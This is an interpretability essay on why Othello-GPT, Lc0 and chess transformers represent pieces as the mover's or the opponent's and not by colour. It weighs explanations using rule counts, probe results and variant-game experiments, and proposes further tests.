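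The past positions in Lc0's input are a less likely source of information about colour, because the engine encodes them all from the current mover's viewpoint. Jenner and colleagues tried replacing them with zeros, copies of the current position or an invented history. This usually changed the output only a little, but sometimes a lot, for reasons they couldn't identify. They then trained the network further to give the same output with or without a history, and it played as well as before.

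Turning the board doesn't guarantee that the network's evaluations from the two players' sides will agree within a game. If a player has only one legal move, the position is worth the same before and after it, so the mover's evaluation beforehand should be the negative of the opponent's afterwards. Lc0's evaluations were off by more than 0.05 in 6.3% of these cases. When the move was Lc0's own recommendation, they were off by that much in 19.5% of cases with 400 search nodes and 53.9% with one. Some of this disagreement arises because the second evaluation starts a move later, so the search reaches further into the game. In one master game, Lc0 recommended moving Black's rook to e8 and put Black's chance of winning at 68%. After the move, with the board turned to face White, it put Black's chance at 0%, because the move had allowed a mate.

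## Why would training favour the mover's view?

Programmers designed engines such as Lc0 to receive the board from the mover's side. Othello-GPT was trained only to predict the next move, which didn't require that view, so encoding pieces as "mine" or "yours" must have been more useful for that task than encoding them as black or white, or easier to learn. Nanda and colleagues leave why such linear features emerge to future work, and nobody seems to have tested the possible reasons against each other.

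Most researchers point out that one network predicts both players' moves. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda argues that this makes ownership more natural than colour, since Black's legal moves become White's if you flip every disc. Karvonen similarly guesses that a chess network learns one "program" and reuses it for both players. If they are right, networks should encode pieces as "mine" or "yours" wherever the rules treat the players alike, at least in the layers that choose moves.

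The attention heads that read every second move suggest that the network may also encode ownership because the easiest way of computing the board produces it. Nanda and colleagues treat these heads as further evidence of the relative code, not as its cause. If the heads are the cause, the code should depend on the players alternating regularly, and it could appear even in a network that doesn't use it.

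The reason may instead lie in Othello itself. Nanda and colleagues call "mine" and "yours" sensible labels "given the symmetric game-play of Othello". Chess is less symmetric because pawns have a direction, and its pieces, unlike Othello discs, never change colour. Davis and colleagues rejected relative labels for chess on the grounds that White and Black play so differently. If so, a chess network might well store colour, or both colour and ownership.

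### Counting the rules for one move

A transformer applies the same weights at every place in the sequence, so the neurons that pick out Black's legal moves also run on White's turns. The neuron that led Nanda to the relative code detects one way of capturing by playing on C0, the leftmost square of the third row in his notation, in which C0 is empty, D1 is yours and E2 is mine. A move to C0 can be legal in 15 other ways. A capture needs at least one of the opponent's discs followed by one of the mover's, so a line of n squares beyond C0 allows n - 1 captures of different lengths.

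| Direction from C0 | Squares in the line | Possible captures |
|---|---|---|
| Along the row | 7 | 6 |
| Down the column | 5 | 4 |
| Up the column | 2 | 1 |
| Diagonally down | 5 | 4 |
| Diagonally up | 2 | 1 |
| All directions | | 16 |

With a relative board, 16 rules are enough to decide whether C0 is legal. With an absolute board, each rule needs two versions, which makes 32. The diagonal capture above becomes "Black to move, white on D1, black on E2" and "White to move, black on D1, white on E2". Over the 60 squares where a player can ever move, the totals are 960 and 1,920. (*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* gives 1,036 patterns, which is the count for all 64 squares, although the four in the centre are never empty.)

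A single neuron can't cover both absolute versions. If Black is +1 and White is -1, and the turn, D1 and E2 are listed in that order, the two versions are (+1, -1, +1) and (-1, +1, -1). These are exact opposites, so any weighted sum that is high for one is equally low for the other. A neuron with a threshold low enough to respond to both would also respond to at least one pattern in every other pair of opposites, and those patterns aren't captures.

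The relative code also gives each rule about twice as many training examples, because both players' turns count towards it. Short patterns like the one on D1 and E2 come up on both players' turns, so it matters little that the colour-swapped twin of a whole position hardly ever appears in the training games.

This count overstates the disadvantage of the absolute code, because a network could store colours and convert them to ownership just before choosing a move. Two neurons per square can multiply colour by turn, so the conversion would take 128 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer, and the network could then use the 960 relative rules. The saving in rules explains why a relative board should exist by the time the network picks legal moves, but not why Othello-GPT shows no linear colour code in its earlier layers.

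The findings give this explanation limited support. Simple rules about which pieces are "mine" and "yours" describe many neurons in layers 5 and 6, and adding the same "mine" vector changes the predicted moves correctly on both players' turns.

### Is ownership easier to compute?

The alternating heads collect the mover's earlier moves without any information about who is Black. Hazineh and colleagues found such heads even in a one-layer network. They could also read the board in mine-or-yours terms from that network's activations. The network did not seem to use this information, though their editing test could have missed some uses.

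But a head could collect Black's moves just as easily. Each move's vector includes its place in the sequence, so the head would only have to favour odd-numbered moves, wherever in the sequence it was reading from. This is arguably simpler, since the head wouldn't have to compare two places. If the first layer recorded discs this way, a linear colour probe should score about 80% there even without accounting for flips, but the actual scores are about 75%. So the ease of separating the two players' moves doesn't explain why colour is missing.

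Captures offer a better explanation. A disc that has just flipped is always "yours" to the player about to move. Neuron 421's rule, that a move on A4 turns the discs below it into "yours", therefore holds whichever colour played there. If the network tracked colours instead, it would need one rule for black's captures and another for white's. When Nanda measured how much each layer contributed to ownership in one position, the MLPs contributed little on most squares but strongly on a stripe of discs that the opponent had just captured.

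Unflipped discs favour an absolute code, and they far outnumber flipped ones. A network with an absolute code could copy their labels unchanged from one position to the next, while a relative code has to reverse them. The reversal takes little computation, however, because an attention head that always reads from an odd number of places back can have it built into its weights.

The relative code makes both the board easier to compute and moves easier to choose, mainly because one set of weights has to serve both players. The two accounts differ on whether a network would still use the relative code in a game where it no longer simplified the choice of legal moves.

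### Games with altered rules

Chawla and colleagues trained networks of Othello-GPT's size on several variants of the game, using 20 million random games of each. In one variant, DelFlank, a player may move next to any of their own discs, and trapped enemy discs leave the board instead of flipping, so discs never change colour. If the relative code depended on discs changing colour, it should be weak or missing in a network trained on DelFlank.

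A relative code can be readable even when discs do not change colour. Linear probes could accurately read mine, yours and empty in every variant. In networks trained on a mixture of two games, adding the probes' vectors also changed the predicted moves to suit the altered board.

Chawla and colleagues used only mine-or-yours labels, so their result doesn't show that DelFlank's networks encode ownership rather than colour. A disc's colour in this variant stays fixed until the disc disappears, so a network might store both. The researchers have released their models, so somebody could train colour probes on them. If the flipping of discs stops ordinary Othello-GPT from storing colour, a single linear colour probe should do much better on DelFlank's networks.

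The variants don't test the other two accounts either. DelFlank still has the same rules for both players. C0 has five neighbouring squares, so a network needs five rules of the form "mine on D1" to decide whether C0 is legal, or ten if the rules refer to colours. Passes also have their own token, so the players always alternate in the sequence.

The mixed networks give some evidence about how readily training reuses a representation. In a variant called NoMidFlip, a capture flips only the two outermost trapped discs, and the other rules are the same as in Othello. When one network learned both games, its probe directions for the two were nearly the same in the early and late layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95. For Othello and DelFlank, the similarity was about 0.67. Training seems to reuse representations where the games allow it, as the idea of one program for both players requires.

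Training evidently doesn't always merge two computations that could be one. In another experiment, Chawla and colleagues mixed ordinary Othello with a copy, called Iago, that has identical rules but scrambled names for the squares. The network could in principle have converted the names and used one board for both games. But the similarity between the two games' sets of directions was only 0.03, no better than chance. Rotating the whole space raised it to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions, so the network had learned the same structure twice and kept the copies apart. NoMidFlip is the closer comparison, though, because Black and White use the same names for the squares.

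### What the same reasoning predicts for chess

In chess, a relative code helps more with some pieces than others. A knight moves the same way for both players, so one rule for "my knight on f3" replaces separate rules for white and black knights. A pawn on e4 can move to e5 if it is White's and to e3 if it is Black's, so the network needs two pawn rules under either code, unless it also mirrors the board. Storing colour should therefore be more useful for pawns than for knights.

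Nanda adds that following a chess game is much easier than following an Othello game, because pieces can't change colour. A chess network might not need to represent the full board. It could find a piece, for example, by looking up that piece's last move and reading off the destination. Training would then push less strongly towards any single encoding.

The conflicting results from chess probes are compatible with a mixed code but don't establish one. A fairer test would score one colour probe separately for knights and pawns, on both players' turns. Each piece type would need its own baseline for how well typical placement predicts colour, because pawns stay close to their own side of the board.

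Storing colour doesn't seem to harm a chess network much. Balogh and Jelasity trained some networks to make colours readable while they learned to predict moves. They then let each network continue games as both players, replacing White's illegal moves and measuring the share of games in which Black's reply was wrong. The extra training raised this share from 19.0% to 26.7% for Stockfish games and lowered it from 28.7% to 21.1% for Lichess games. Across their six collections of games, it rose in four and fell in two. A linear record of colour would probably have a more consistent effect if it were a great help or a great hindrance.

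### Training without preparing for later moves

A transformer uses the position after move 20 to predict move 21, but later positions can also read information from it through attention. Training can therefore reward the network for storing something at move 20 that only becomes useful at move 40. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained an Othello network without this delayed reward. Later positions could still read earlier ones, but their errors no longer adjusted what the earlier ones stored. Training became less stable, the network predicted moves less well, and linear probes recovered much less of the board.

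Predicting the next move and preparing information for later positions favour different codes. Predicting the next move only requires a record of who owns each disc now, but information for later positions would be more convenient as colour, which doesn't reverse when the turn changes. Removing the reward for preparation should therefore, if anything, push a network further towards ownership. Ordinary Othello-GPT is trained with that reward and still shows no linear colour code, so the reward must favour colour only weakly.

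Rofin and colleagues' probes can't distinguish a mine/yours encoding from a black/white one. The researchers labelled each disc +1 for the player to move and -1 for the opponent, but trained a separate probe for each place in the sequence. Because passes have their own token in these games, the same player is always to move at a given place. Colour labels would therefore have given identical scores, as they would for Karvonen's separate probes for each player's turns.

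They also traced what led an ordinary network to represent each disc. They called a square useful if flipping its disc would change the set of legal moves. The table gives a 95% confidence interval for each influence, and a positive number means the influence helped the representation develop.

| Source of the influence | Useful squares | Other squares |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next move | 2.85 to 12.38 | -4.69 to 2.74 |
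| Helping later predictions | -1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Sharing weights with other places | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

Training a network to predict the next move doesn't clearly encourage it to represent discs that don't affect that move. The network still represents them, though less well. The main reason seems to be that it uses the same weights throughout a game, so what it learns at one point carries over to the rest. A rule learned on Black's turns could therefore also work on White's.

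To save computation, Rofin and colleagues measured only every fourth place, from the 4th to the 56th. It is always the same player's turn at those places, so the measurements don't compare the two players' turns. They also cover only the 16 central squares, in a single training run of a six-layer network.

### What programmers get for free

A programmer can flip the position to the mover's view exactly, changing the geometry of the board as well as the piece labels. In *Predicting Chess Puzzle Difficulty with Transformers* (2024), the network receives separate planes for the mover's and the opponent's pieces, and the program mirrors the board whenever Black is to move. The program also encodes only every second position of a puzzle, so the solver is always the one to move. The network therefore doesn't use any neurons or layers for these steps.

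Othello-GPT has to work out ownership from the list of moves again after every move. The result is only approximately right, though some of the errors that probes find may come from the probes themselves. According to Nanda, the network needs about five layers to compute the board. He counts 64 directions for ownership and 60 for whether a square is empty, which take up 124 of the 512 dimensions if each direction has its own dimension. A separate record of colour would add another 64.

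A learned code can keep colour alongside ownership if both are useful, whereas an engine that receives only a relative board needs an extra input to recover the colours, as Go engines do for komi. In chess, a learned relative code also need not mirror the board, and the only evidence of mirroring so far is a single feature.

Programmers don't always choose the mover's view either. *RePAIR* (2026) gives a chess network separate planes for White's and Black's pieces and another for the current player. The network trains on sequences of boards, some of which are hidden. Encoding pieces by colour suits this task because the piece planes change little from one board to the next. A move-predicting transformer might also encode pieces by colour if its training placed more weight on how the board changes and less on what the next player can do.

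### Experiments that could decide

Letting the players capture in different directions would remove the advantage of shared rules. If Black captured only along rows and columns, and White only along diagonals, Black would have 11 possible captures from C0 and White would have five. A network would need 16 rules under either code, because no rule would serve both players. If linear probes still found ownership but not colour, shared rules could not be the reason, and the alternating attention heads would be a more likely explanation. The experiment would need several training runs, since a network might learn one code by chance when neither has an advantage.

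Changing the turn order would test whether the attention heads produce the relative code. The games could let a player move twice in a row at random, with a token before each move naming the colour to play. Counting back from the latest move would then no longer show who made a move, but the rules for legal moves would still be the same for both players. If the heads produce the relative code, the network should encode pieces by colour instead. If the shared rules produce it, the network should still convert the board to mine and yours once it has read the colour token. Before that token, it is unclear which player is "me", so colour would be the natural choice. The experimenter should therefore probe the network both before and after it reads the colour token.

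Adding colour tokens without changing the turn order would be less informative, because the network could ignore them and keep counting moves. Game records that name the colour of every move already exist for Go. *The Go Transformer* (2020) describes fine-tuning the language model GPT-2 on such records. The fine-tuned model alternated the colours correctly through whole games, but it could have done so by copying the pattern, regardless of what it stored about the board.

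The most direct test of shared weights would adapt another of Rofin and colleagues' methods. On simple artificial tasks, they gave a network one set of weights for the first part of a sequence and another for the rest. An Othello network could instead have one set for Black's turns and one for White's. Each set would only predict one player's moves, so a code that works for both players would not improve its predictions. If sharing weights aligns the two players' boards, a "mine" probe trained on Black's turns should fail on White's, even after swapping its answers.
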